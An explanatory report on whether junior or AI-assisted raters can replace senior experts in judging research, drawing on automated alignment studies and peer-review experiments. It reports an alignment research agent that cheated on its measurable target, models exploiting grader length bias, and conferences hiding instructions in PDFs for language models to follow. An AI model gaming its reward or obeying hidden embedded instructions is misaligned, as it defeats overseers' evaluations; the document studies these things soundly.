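# Substituting junior or AI-assisted raters for senior experts in research evaluation

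## Why look for substitutes for senior experts, and what must they be able to do?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their builders and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Much of it is experimental. For example, researchers train a model to misbehave in a known way and try to catch it, or test whether a new training method makes a model less inclined to flatter its users. Some of it is closer to philosophy, such as working out how an advanced system might come to deceive its overseers. AI systems now do part of the experimental work. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes Claude, nine copies of Claude spent five days looking for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best that the strong model could reach.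 Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in seven days. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had similar agents work on ten known faults of language models, including deception and flattery. For seven of those faults, they compared the agents' methods with ideas from experienced researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, though the humans had no chance to revise theirs. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) report another agent that reduces such faults with little human help.

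All of these agents had a measurable target. Anthropic chose its problem for that reason and warned that most alignment problems are less neat. Even with a score to aim at, one agent cheated by ignoring the teacher and telling the strong model to pick the most common answer, and the winning method gave no statistically significant gain on a production model. Other research problems often have no score at all. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates crisp tasks, which have clear criteria and answers that experts agree on, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge (anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus). On others people make systematic errors, and alignment has many of these tasks because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see what it does.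 Researchers instead study stand-ins such as honesty tests and deliberately flawed models, and somebody must then decide how far the results apply to the real case. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the greatest difficulty in what he calls conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking and arguing about it. People therefore have to read and rate the work, and their ratings can be used to filter out bad work, rank what remains, or serve as the reward that trains the next research agent.

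Few people can give those ratings well. Alignment is a young field and, as Carlsmith notes, it does not have many experts to supply feedback. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues cost about $4 an hour to run, against the $150 an hour that the human researchers received, and they turned out more methods than a person could check by rerunning them. Training is hungrier still. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a model to write plans for alignment experiments, and doing so directly on an expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 ratings. At half an hour a plan, that would come to 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. (A stronger model played the expert.)

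Computer science conferences ran into the same shortage earlier. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reports that submissions to two of the largest AI conferences had more than quadrupled in five years, while the number of qualified reviewers grew far more slowly. One of the two, NeurIPS, found 36 per cent of its 2016 reviewers by asking authors to volunteer, and 70 per cent of those volunteers were PhD students. Conferences have thus been replacing senior reviewers with junior ones for a decade, mostly out of need. This is one reason why so much of the evidence on whether such substitution works comes from peer review.

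### What the word "senior" covers

A rater is a person or model that judges a piece of research, and a reviewer is a rater who also writes a report. Senior experts are researchers with a long record in the field, whose judgement others usually take as the standard. Junior raters are students, postdocs or newcomers who have published and reviewed little.

That contrast mixes four things. Seniority is the length and standing of a rater's career. Subject knowledge is knowledge of the paper's topic, and someone who has been a professor for thirty years may have less of it than a second-year student who works on nothing else. Reviewing experience is practice at judging other people's work. Effort is the time and care a rater gives to the paper.

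Reviewers' experience, subject knowledge and workload can vary separately, as they did at the ICML 2020 conference. Stelmakh and colleagues picked 52 novices, nearly all of them students or recent graduates, from a larger group of volunteers and added them to a pool of 3,012 regular reviewers. Only 37 per cent of the novices had reviewed before. They rated their own expertise on the papers slightly lower than the regulars did (2.83 against 2.98 on a four-point scale), but the conference's matching software scored them as closer to the papers they received (0.88 against 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match). Which group appears to know more therefore depends on how subject knowledge is measured. The novices also had three papers each, where the regulars averaged 5.4, and they wrote reviews two-thirds longer. If two such groups differ in quality, any of these differences could be the cause. The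 cause matters because organisers can easily lighten a student's workload and, with a little more effort, assign papers on familiar topics, but they can't supply twenty years of experience in the field.

Substitution replaces the senior rating with a junior or AI-assisted one, while augmentation keeps the senior rating and adds the new one. Suppose that a paper has ten faults, of which a senior expert finds eight and a junior rater finds three, including the two that the senior missed. Together they find all ten, but the junior alone would miss seven. Evidence that junior or AI comments improve a senior's review is therefore weak evidence that they could replace the senior's review. Augmentation also saves no senior time unless it makes the senior faster.

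Real arrangements often mix the two. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade research plans throughout training and kept human experts, who were slow and expensive, for the final comparison. A junior rater who screens papers before a senior reads them is also a substitute, at least on the papers the junior rejects.

### Four yardsticks for a good rater

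In many peer-review studies, an editor or meta-reviewer (the senior committee member who oversees a paper's reviews) grades the quality of each review. At ICML 2020, Stelmakh and colleagues asked meta-reviewers whether each review failed, met or exceeded expectations, without telling them which reviewers were novices. This kind of grade covers the whole review, including whether it would help the authors. But each meta-reviewer handled about 20 submissions, and roughly a quarter of the reviews were never graded. A meta-reviewer who has not worked through the paper cannot notice a flaw that the review missed, and may give a high grade to a review that is long and courteous but wrong.

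Counting faults avoids that problem. In a planted-error study, researchers put known mistakes into a paper and measure what share of them each reviewer finds, so the right answer is known, at least for the planted mistakes. The count leaves out any kind of mistake that nobody thought to plant, and it cannot show whether a reviewer would recognise a technically clean paper as pointless. AI-written research may make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make errors unlike human ones, and imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test to the model being tested. A researcher listing typical mistakes would probably not include that.

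Other studies treat the judgement of senior experts as correct and measure how closely junior raters match it. This approach suits questions that specialists can answer and outsiders cannot, and Bowkis and colleagues recommend such questions for testing methods meant to help non-experts. But a rater who repeats the experts' mistakes scores perfectly. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a medium called the luminiferous aether carried light, so a student in 1880 who agreed with them would have scored well despite being wrong. Where the experts disagree, there is also no single answer to match.

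The remaining way to check raters is to have them predict how an experiment will turn out, or which line of work will succeed, and wait for the outcome. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) applies a version of this to proposals, scoring them by how well they match later papers. Experts who compared 60 pairs preferred the proposals of a model tuned to this measure 25 times and proposals derived from published papers 25 times, with 10 ties, so the score seems to have some connection with quality. Still, what a field publishes next depends partly on fashion. The result of a specific experiment is a cleaner test, but somebody has to run the experiment, and a low score from the rater may be why nobody does. This check is of little use for conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because by his definition no such result is available when someone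 has to judge the work.

### Putting numbers on a rater

Suppose a junior rater reviews 20 papers, 5 of which have a serious flaw, and flags 4 of the flawed papers and 3 of the sound ones. The rater's *sensitivity* is the share of flawed papers flagged, 4 out of 5, or 80 per cent. *Specificity* is the share of sound papers left unflagged, 12 out of 15, which is also 80 per cent. Describing a rater requires both figures. Someone who never flags anything would be right about 15 of the 20 papers, or 75 per cent, but would have a sensitivity of zero.

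These figures assume that we know which 5 papers are flawed. The fact or judgement used to decide this is the *reference standard*. Suppose a panel of seniors decided, and missed a sixth flawed paper that the junior flagged. The study would count that flag as a false alarm. With the error corrected, the junior's sensitivity is 5 out of 6 (83 per cent) and the specificity is 12 out of 14 (86 per cent), so the published figures understate the junior's accuracy.

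*Inter-rater reliability* is the degree to which independent raters of the same work agree beyond chance, and measuring it requires no reference standard. If a second rater also flags 7 of the 20 papers, including 5 that the first rater flagged, the two agree on those 5 and on the 11 that neither flagged. That is 16 of the 20, or 80 per cent. But two people who each flagged 7 papers at random would agree on about 54.5 per cent of them (0.35² + 0.65²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or about 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Reliable raters can still be wrong. If both had flagged the same 7 sound papers, kappa would be 1, but they would have found none of the flaws.

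### Which errors matter for which use

A filter only has to put each paper on the right side of the line. It doesn't matter if a rater cannot tell a good paper from an excellent one, and lowering the pass mark corrects for a rater who scores everything too low. The filter's usefulness depends on how often the rater passes bad work, how often they reject good work, and how common bad work is. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs by their agents and excluded the 2.4 per cent in which they detected cheating, about 38 runs. A rater with the 80 per cent sensitivity and specificity of the example above would catch about 30 of those and also flag more than 300 honest runs. That might be acceptable if a senior expert then checks everything flagged. Otherwise, the filter rejects about ten honest runs for each cheating run it catches, and still passes about 8 cheating runs.

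Rankings are used to choose what to pursue, so mistakes matter a great deal near the top and not at all among the weak papers. A uniformly harsh rater does no harm if they score every paper, but distorts the order when different raters score different papers. Random error also does damage, because the top-ranked work got there partly by luck. Chen and colleagues note that their winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so its score is biased upwards. Experts may not help much at the top either, since they were unanimous in only 5 to 12 per cent of cases in the comparison of proposals described above.

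A training reward works differently again. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a rater scores them, and training makes the better-scored answers more likely. Ye and Benton give an approximation for how much a small step of training on a substitute's scores improves the score that the expert would give:

change in expert score ≈ η × average of (expert's score × substitute's advantage)

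Here η is the step size, and the advantage is the substitute's score for an answer minus its average score for that prompt. A rater who is equally harsh on every answer does no harm, because the subtraction removes the harshness. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of ratings. Goel and colleagues could therefore accept an imperfect grader as long as its scores were "directionally correct". Human experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70 per cent of research goals.

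Errors that always lean the same way do not cancel, and the model learns to exploit them. In early runs by Goel and colleagues, plans kept getting longer because longer plans satisfy more checklist items and model graders tend to favour length, so the researchers had to impose a strict limit. When Ye and Benton used a weak model as the grader, training achieved 39 per cent of the possible improvement in experiment plans, but only 8 per cent in short stories, before the expert's scores began to fall. In some later rounds of the story training, the expert's scores fell even while the two graders' scores still correlated positively. The formula holds for one small step, and each step changes the work that the rater has to judge, so good agreement measured beforehand does not guarantee that later steps will improve the work.

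It is unclear how far even ordinary prose escapes this problem. Bowkis and colleagues count writing among the fuzzy tasks on which people can give a reliable training signal, whereas *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) attributes the lack of expert-level AI writing to reward models that score slop too high and expert work too low.

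## How much reviewing credited to senior researchers is done by others?

Testing whether junior raters can match senior experts requires judgements that senior experts made themselves. Journal archives are an unreliable source of these. Editors usually invite established researchers to review, but the person invited is often not the one who writes the report the journal keeps. Professors pass manuscripts to their students and postdocs, and reviewers of every rank can now pass them to a language model.

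### Ghostwritten reviews

*Co-reviewing and ghostwriting by early-career researchers in the peer review of manuscripts* (McDowell, Knutsen and colleagues, 2019) is the main survey of junior researchers reviewing for senior ones. In the paper, co-reviewing means contributing ideas or text to a report that someone else was invited to write, and it becomes ghostwriting when the editor never learns the contributor's name. McDowell and colleagues first searched the literature and found 36 articles on junior researchers in peer review, none of which dealt with ghostwriting in any detail. They then ran an online questionnaire for a month in 2018 and received 498 replies, 63 per cent of them from postdocs and about three quarters from the life sciences.

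Of these respondents, 73 per cent had co-reviewed, and more than a third of that group had done so more than five times. Of the 374 who answered a question about whether their supervisor had ever withheld their name from the editor, 46 per cent said yes and 32 per cent did not know. In response to a separate question, about 44 per cent said they had written a report that their supervisor then edited and submitted under the supervisor's name alone.

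McDowell and colleagues report that about half of their respondents had ghostwritten peer reviews, though the share depends a little on who is counted. The 171 people who knew that a supervisor had withheld their name make up only a third of the full sample. Including everyone who had written a full report without knowingly getting credit for it brings the count to 258, or just over half.

How much the supervisors added is harder to establish. In the survey, 52 per cent of respondents had taken no part in any editing with their supervisor. That figure includes 17 per cent who knew that a supervisor had at some point submitted their review unedited under the supervisor's own name. The other 35 per cent did not know what had happened to their work, so the true share whose reviews were submitted unedited may be higher than 17 per cent. Most respondents (81 per cent) considered ghostwriting unethical,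 although 95 per cent thought co-reviewing was good training.

The sample probably over-represents people with a grievance. McDowell and colleagues recruited through the blog, mailing lists and social media of Future of Research, a non-profit with many contacts among biomedical postdocs. They recognised the problem and asked more than 25 heads of laboratories to pass an identical questionnaire to their groups, but received only 12 replies, too few to use. The survey also provides little evidence about computer science, where most reviewing is for conferences.

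The survey counted people, not reports. A postdoc who ghostwrote one report counts the same as one who ghostwrote twenty, so even a perfect sample could not show what share of senior-signed reports juniors wrote. Nobody graded the ghostwritten reports either. The closest evidence on quality is a trial at Elsevier's journals, mentioned by McDowell and colleagues, in which editors did not rate co-reviewed reports as poor and more than half were considering inviting the co-reviewers to review in future. But those co-reviewers worked openly alongside a senior researcher, so the trial is evidence about augmentation. A student who writes the whole report alone may do much worse, or just as well.

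### Why supervisors leave names out, and what editors ask for now

Of the respondents who knew that their supervisor had left their name out, 73 per cent had never discussed it with the supervisor. Among those who had, 43 per cent were told that reports do not have co-authors or that their contribution was too small. Another 39 per cent were told that the journal barred junior reviewers or required a permission that the supervisor had not sought. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines many journals follow, tells supervisors to ask the editor before involving a student. Supervisors who did not ask can name the student only by admitting to a breach of confidentiality, so this rule, which is meant to control who sees a manuscript, also gives them a reason to hide the student's involvement.

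Some journals have since made it easier for reviewers to disclose that they had help. Macarelli and Merkle (2025), in *The value of joint peer review between early career researchers and supervisors*, name *Nature Communications*, the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* and *FASEB Journal* among those that explicitly permit joint reviews, and note that many others agree when asked. They recommend that the supervisor clear the arrangement with the editor, that both people read the paper and draft a review separately, and that they then meet and merge the drafts. The separate drafts would be excellent data for comparing a junior with a senior on the same paper, but the editor receives only the merged text and cannot tell from it who found which fault.

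Conferences have different rules about outside help. The NeurIPS 2026 handbook forbids reviewers to share a submission with anyone. Reviewers who need help are supposed to have the helper formally invited through OpenReview, the conference's reviewing website. The helper then at least appears in the records, as do the students whom conferences recruit openly.

### Reviews drafted by language models

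The most widely quoted figure for AI-written reviews comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a detector on about 70,000 reviews for the 2026 conference. The detector labelled 15,899 of them (21 per cent) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram Labs, which published the analysis, sells the detector. As a check, Emi also ran it on reviews from ICLR 2022, written before ChatGPT was released, and it labelled none as fully AI-generated.

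Detectors work in two main ways. Many open-source ones use a language model to calculate how predictable a text is, word by word, and label it machine-written if its predictability exceeds a threshold. Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero are classifiers trained on large collections of human texts and AI-written counterparts. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier and had language models produce others for the same papers, with varying amounts of human input.

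Pangram caught 98 per cent of the reviews that a model had written from scratch and raised no false alarms on purely human ones. GPTZero did nearly as well, while the best open-source detector caught only about 70 per cent. When a person had written a review and a model had polished it, Pangram and GPTZero each wrongly labelled it AI-generated about 3 per cent of the time. After a commercial paraphrasing tool had reworked a set of fully AI-written reviews to disguise them, Pangram labelled only 45 per cent of them "AI" and another 48 per cent "mixed".

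An error rate of 3 per cent on polished reviews cannot explain the ICLR figure of 21 per cent, even if every reviewer had used a model for polishing. But Saha and colleagues got that low rate by withholding the paper from the model and telling it to preserve the reviewer's content. Without these precautions, the models sometimes added points of their own, and Pangram labelled around 20 per cent of the polished reviews "AI". It gave the same label to 93 per cent of the reviews that a model had expanded from a person's list of main points. The 21 per cent is therefore best read as the share of reviews in which a model supplied much of the wording, though in an unknown number of them the judgement was still the reviewer's own.

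Pangram missed most light use of AI. It labelled about three quarters of the AI-polished reviews as human, so the true share of ICLR reviews with some AI involvement may well be higher than Emi found. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) found a growing AI presence in samples of reviews from ICLR and *Nature Communications* between 2022 and 2025, and likewise warns that its percentages probably understate AI-assisted writing.

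ICML 2026 offers better evidence, because its organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to one of two rules on using language models and later asked them what they had done. One rule banned the models. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5 per cent of survey respondents under the ban admitted using a model. Under the looser rule, 36.5 per cent admitted at least one forbidden use. Pangram's estimates of model use were higher. It classed only 52 per cent of reviews written under the ban as human-written, and 37 per cent of those written under the looser rule.

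Nearly half of the reviews that should have involved no language model showed signs of one, about twice the share of surveyed reviewers who admitted using one. Part of the difference may come from spelling and grammar checkers, which the ban allowed. Reviewers who broke the rule may also have been less likely to answer the survey, since they had little reason to, even anonymously. The survey drew only 1,486 responses from a conference with nearly 20,000 reviewers and area chairs.

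According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers also hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, invisible to a human reader, for any language model to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use the right pair by chance, and they put the probability of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. The method detected 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model. Those reviews made up about 1 per cent of all reviews at the conference, which is a minimum because the method catches only reviewers who upload the PDF and paste in the answer with little change. The organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by offenders who owed the conference reviews in return for their own submissions.

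This use of language models had little visible effect on outcomes. Kim and colleagues found average paper scores of 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the looser rule, although reported use was 22.5 per cent under the ban and 91.5 per cent under the looser rule. Reviews under the looser rule were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better. However, the experiment compared rules, and the looser rule still left the judging to people, so the results do not show how fully AI-written reviews affect scores. At ICLR, Emi found that scores rose with the amount of AI text in a review and concluded that reviewers were also delegating their judgement. That is plausible, but reviewers who delegate may already be more lenient or more hurried.

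### The conferences' current rules

ICLR required reviewers for its 2026 conference to disclose any use of a language model, and ICLR (2025) warned that those who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. ICLR's current *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* also requires reviewers who generate or edit any part of a review with a model to file their original assessment, written without help, and their exchanges with the model. The organisers treat a substantial mismatch between that assessment and the final review as misrepresentation. If reviewers comply, ICLR will have a record, which journals lack, of what each reviewer thought before using the model.

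ICML's looser 2026 rule lets reviewers ask a model, for example, to clarify a concept or find related work, but not to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors. NeurIPS bars reviewers from giving submissions to any model it has not approved, and is running its own experiment in which some reviewers can consult a model inside OpenReview. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that NeurIPS also hid instructions in its papers this year. One reviewer who found the hidden text assumed that the authors had planted it, and at first rejected the paper.

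Rules that allow polishing but forbid drafting are hard to enforce, because detectors confuse the two. Saha and colleagues calculate that a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent across the more than 75,000 reviews at NeurIPS 2025 would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations. A total ban is easier to enforce with a detector, but the results at ICML suggest that many reviewers will ignore it. Those who broke the rules there often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what the rules allowed. The blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* argues that the only remedies on offer make producing papers more onerous, so people naturally offload work to language models. It predicts that next year they will check for hidden text first.

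### What this means for comparisons with senior experts

Junior researchers and language models already stand in for invited reviewers, probably on a large scale. A supervisor may pick a student who knows the topic well or one who is free, and the editor often isn't told that a student was involved. Nobody compares these reviews with what the senior researcher would have written, so the continued normal operation of journals is not evidence that the substitutes are good enough.

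The missing labels can also distort research on seniority. Suppose seniors find 60 per cent of a paper's faults and juniors find 40 per cent, but juniors secretly wrote 30 of every 100 reports filed under senior names. The "senior" reports will then identify 54 per cent of the faults on average (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40), and a study that relies on the names will measure a gap of 14 points instead of 20. If both groups also rely on the same language model, the gap may narrow further without any change in either group's skill. Measures of agreement have a similar problem, because a student who closely matches a "senior" report may be matching another student's work or the same model's output.

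Saha and colleagues chose reviews from before 2018 because they could be sure that people had written them, but that cutoff doesn't exclude reports that postdocs ghostwrote for professors. A study that uses senior judgement as its reference standard therefore has to collect new reviews from named experts who do the reading themselves and record any help.

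## Do students and first-time reviewers do worse at computer science conferences?

Conferences are better than journals for comparing junior and senior reviewers because organisers sign students up under their own names, record how they recruited each reviewer, and often ask a meta-reviewer to grade every review. The main studies date from before ChatGPT, so people wrote the reviews, though a few professors may have passed theirs to a student without saying so. In these studies, students and first-time reviewers get about the same grades as experienced reviewers, and sometimes better ones. But a good grade is weak evidence that the reviewer judged the paper correctly, and the students with the best grades had first passed a test that few other reviewers take.

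### The ICML 2020 experiment

That test was part of the novice experiment at ICML 2020. Stelmakh and colleagues wrote to mailing lists at five leading American universities and asked master's students and early PhD students in machine learning to review one paper each. Those who wrote strong reviews would join the conference's reviewers. Two hundred people signed up, 187 said which papers they preferred, and 134 turned in a review. The papers were 19 manuscripts provided by colleagues, and none had public reviews that a student could copy.

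Stelmakh and colleagues then removed the scores from the reviews so that only the text counted. For 14 of the papers, the authors rated the reviews they had received. Members of the research team read the reviews of 17 papers, and an outside expert read those of the other two. The researchers invited the 52 students whose reviews had impressed everyone who read them, or 39 per cent of the students who had turned in a review, and all 52 accepted.

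At the conference, each novice reviewed three papers, joining three regular reviewers on each. A senior researcher was available to answer the novices' questions. The organisers sent them examples of good practice, such as how to lead a discussion, and more reminders than the regular reviewers got. The organisers also read the novices' first drafts and asked many of them to fix reviews that discussed the authors instead of the paper. The meta-reviewers graded the reviews after this round of corrections.

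The regular reviewers came in two groups. The programme chairs chose 2,060 "curated" reviewers for their years of publishing and reviewing, for above-average reviewing at NeurIPS 2019, or on a meta-reviewer's recommendation. The other 952 nominated themselves, which required two papers at leading conferences and some reviewing experience. Most of these self-nominated reviewers were early in their careers.

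| | Selected novices | Self-nominated regulars | Curated regulars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-reviewers' grade (1 to 3) | 2.26 | 2.02 | 2.11 |
| Length of review (characters) | 4,759 | 2,647 | 2,953 |
| Initial score given to the paper (1 to 6) | 3.34 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Self-rated expertise (1 to 4) | 2.83 | 2.92 | 3.01 |
| Joined the discussion of the paper | 68% | 54% | 60% |
| Updated the review after the authors' reply | 61% | 34% | 47% |

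The two regular groups together averaged 2.08 in the meta-reviewers' blind grading. Thirty per cent of the novices' reviews exceeded expectations, compared with 14 per cent of the regulars' (Stelmakh, 2020, *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer-review process*). Combined with the averages, those shares imply that about 4 per cent of the novices' reviews and 6 per cent of the regulars' fell below expectations. The novices' lead therefore comes almost entirely from having more reviews that exceeded expectations.

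The comparison uses 111 graded novice reviews from only 52 people. The significance test treats these reviews as independent, so the reported p-value (below .001) is probably too small. Stelmakh and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only papers that a novice had reviewed, so that the same meta-reviewers graded everyone. The curated group's average rose to 2.14, and its difference from the novices was no longer significant at the usual level (p = .058). The gap narrowed only from 0.15 to 0.12, so most of the lost significance is due to the smaller sample, which included just 214 curated reviews.

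### Selection, mentoring and being junior

These results don't show that an average student reviews as well as an experienced researcher. The 82 students who submitted a trial review but weren't invited never reviewed for ICML in the experiment, so nobody knows what grades they would have received. Every selected novice was also offered mentoring, so the results can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of mentoring.

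The self-nominated reviewers are a better guide to what happens when a conference simply lets in more junior people, because they had no trial round or special mentoring. They averaged 2.02 against 2.11 for the curated group, a small deficit half the size of the selected novices' lead over the regulars as a whole. Even this comparison doesn't isolate seniority, because the programme chairs had picked some curated reviewers for being good at reviewing. The self-nominated group also seems to have lost interest later in the conference. They offered to review more papers than the curated reviewers did and more of them met the deadline, but they took less part in the discussions and updated fewer reviews. The meta-reviewers gave their grades at the end, when they would have remembered this most clearly.

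The students' records did little to predict who would do well in the trial. Of the 134 who turned in a review, 36 per cent had reviewed before and 72 per cent had published something. Among the 52 whom Stelmakh and colleagues chose, the figures were 37 and 77 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the chosen students met ICML's publishing and reviewing requirements for self-nomination, so its normal rules would have turned away most of the group that went on to get the best grades. Anyone recruiting junior raters should probably ask for a sample of their work before looking at their publications.

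Selecting and mentoring these students also took fairly little senior time. Stelmakh and colleagues estimate that selection took two to four days of work from the person running the conference's workflow and two to four hours from the programme chairs. Mentoring all 52 students took about half the effort of one meta-reviewer's job. The conference received 154 extra reviews as a result.

Besides a lighter load, the novices had papers that suited them better. The organisers assigned their papers by hand, and 99 per cent of the assignments were papers that the novice had asked for, against 88 per cent for the regulars. This was partly because the novices had volunteered for more papers, which gave the organisers more to choose from. Stelmakh and colleagues reasonably do not regard the difference in load as a flaw, since they wanted to know whether novices could be useful if they got special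 treatment. But a professor with three well-chosen papers might also have written longer and better reviews, so the experiment cannot show that seniority is unimportant.

Some of the remaining differences are harder to assess. The novices knew that they were part of an experiment and may have wanted to justify their selection. The pandemic began during the review period and may have affected senior reviewers with families more. Stelmakh and colleagues found that the 305 regular reviewers from the same five universities averaged 2.11, the same as the curated group as a whole, so attending a top university probably does not explain the result.

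Stelmakh and colleagues warn that their result "absolutely does not imply" that novices can entirely replace experienced reviewers. They suggest that juniors might check technical details such as proofs while seniors judge a paper's importance, which is sensible, but the experiment did not test it. Every paper with a novice also had three regular reviewers, so the novices were an addition and nobody had to rely on their verdicts.

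### Longer reviews get better grades

ICML did not define "quality" for its meta-reviewers. Stelmakh and colleagues worried that busy meta-reviewers might have judged it by something easy to see, such as length. That could have raised the novices' ratings, because their reviews were two-thirds longer than the regulars'.

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 to test whether length alone changes how people judge a review. They padded ten real reviews without adding information, for example by pasting in the paper's abstract, repeating the reviewer's summary in other sections, and writing out the multiple-choice answers as sentences. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They randomly assigned 458 people who had reviewed or meta-reviewed other papers at the conference to see either an original or a padded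 version.

On a seven-point scale, the padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. Padding had its largest effect on ratings of whether the review covered everything it should, raising them by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. Evaluators even thought the padded reviews showed a slightly better understanding of the paper. Experience reduced the preference for padded reviews only partly, if at all. The 124 meta-reviewers favoured padding by 0.39 points, compared with 0.58 for the ordinary reviewers, and Goldberg and colleagues regard the two effects as similar in size.

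By a rough calculation, padding alone can produce a lead about as large as the one novices had at ICML. When two versions of the same review are graded by different meta-reviewers, the padded version beats the original 61 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Based on the shares worked out above, a novice review at ICML beats a regular one about 58 per cent of the time.

This does not prove that length explains the novices' grades. The padding nearly tripled the length of the reviews, far more than the difference at ICML. ICML's three-point scale also produces many ties, which pull the figure towards 50 per cent. The novices' extra text was probably not filler. Authors in the trial round said the students had found errors in their papers, and one called most of the reviews "more detailed and more useful" than those from another leading conference. Comparing novice and regular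 reviews of the same length would be a fairer test. Length bias could also have helped the senior side, since the curated reviewers wrote about 12 per cent more than the self-nominated ones.

Goldberg and colleagues also found that graders often disagreed. When two people graded the same two reviews and neither gave them equal grades, they ranked them in opposite orders about 30 per cent of the time (guessing would give 50 per cent). This noise makes a real difference between juniors and seniors harder to detect, but it doesn't favour either group. A preference for long reviews favours the group that writes longer ones, and collecting more grades will not remove that bias.

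### Results from other conferences

In 2016 NeurIPS, then called NIPS, asked authors to volunteer as reviewers. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) compared these volunteers with invited reviewers. Each reviewer scored papers from 1 to 5 on quality, novelty, impact and clarity. The only statistically significant difference was in clarity, which volunteers scored about 0.08 standard deviations lower.

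Shah and colleagues also compared how often two reviewers from the same group ranked a pair of papers in opposite orders, and found no significant difference between volunteers and invited reviewers. However, they had only about 40 such comparisons among the volunteers for each criterion, too few to rule out a sizeable gap. Professors were more confident in their reviews than students were, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the study had no independent measure of which papers were good, so it is unknown whether that confidence was justified. The study also looked only at scores and not at the text of the reviews, so it could not detect whether one group missed far more errors while giving the same average score.

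NeurIPS 2020 was the first to require all authors to agree to review if asked (Synced, 2020). Area chairs graded each review on the same three levels as at ICML, and the top 8 per cent of reviewers were offered free registration. Goldberg and colleagues write that invited reviewers did no better than those recruited from among the submitting authors, while Stelmakh and colleagues describe the author-reviewers' reviews as marginally worse. Both papers report that less experienced reviewers received slightly higher grades than more experienced ones. Stelmakh and colleagues specify that the less experienced group were reviewing for their first major machine learning conference.

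This suggests a simpler explanation for the ICML result: people try harder the first time. Stelmakh and colleagues reply that the novices' lead at ICML was considerably larger than the first-timers' lead at NeurIPS, and that the NeurIPS analysis did not account for where reviewers worked. Both points are reasonable, but first-time effort could still explain part of the lead. If it does, a junior who writes excellent first reviews may be much less careful by the hundredth, which would be a problem for anyone hoping to use the same few people to rate a steady stream of AI-written research.

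The conference on Mining Software Repositories (MSR) came closer to replacing regular reviewers with junior ones. In 2021 and 2022 it ran a shadow committee, whose junior members reviewed papers for practice without affecting decisions. In 2023 and 2024 two junior reviewers joined three regular ones on each paper, and their views counted. Tantithamthavorn, Novielli and colleagues (2025) report in *Blended PC Peer Review Model* that the organisers cut the team to three for MSR 2025, and that one of the three was a junior on 110 of 157 papers. Before 2021 all three would have been regular reviewers.

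The organisers chose these 110 juniors from 248 applicants, mainly on research experience, and gave priority to people near the end of their PhDs. Each junior received training and reviewed one paper, while regular reviewers had two to four. A more senior colleague commented on each junior's review before the authors saw it.

Afterwards Tantithamthavorn and colleagues asked authors to rate the reviews they had received, without telling them which one came from a junior reviewer. The authors rated 70 per cent of the junior reviews as good or better, compared with 59 per cent of the regular ones. These figures cover only 43 junior and 65 regular reviews, so a simple 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 points in favour of the regular reviews to nearly 30 in favour of the junior ones. The response rate among authors was 18 per cent. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues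 also point out that only 16 per cent of respondents correctly guessed which reviewer was the junior. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so many respondents probably did not guess at all, and the 16 per cent figure is weak evidence of how similar the reviews were.

Authors tend to favor positive reviews of their own papers. In the NeurIPS 2022 data, Goldberg and colleagues matched pairs of reviews of the same paper that were similar in length and had similar grades from people other than the authors. Authors still rated the review recommending acceptance 1.4 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than the one recommending rejection. This bias probably did not help the juniors at MSR, because they scored papers slightly lower on average than the regulars did (2.18 against 2.26).

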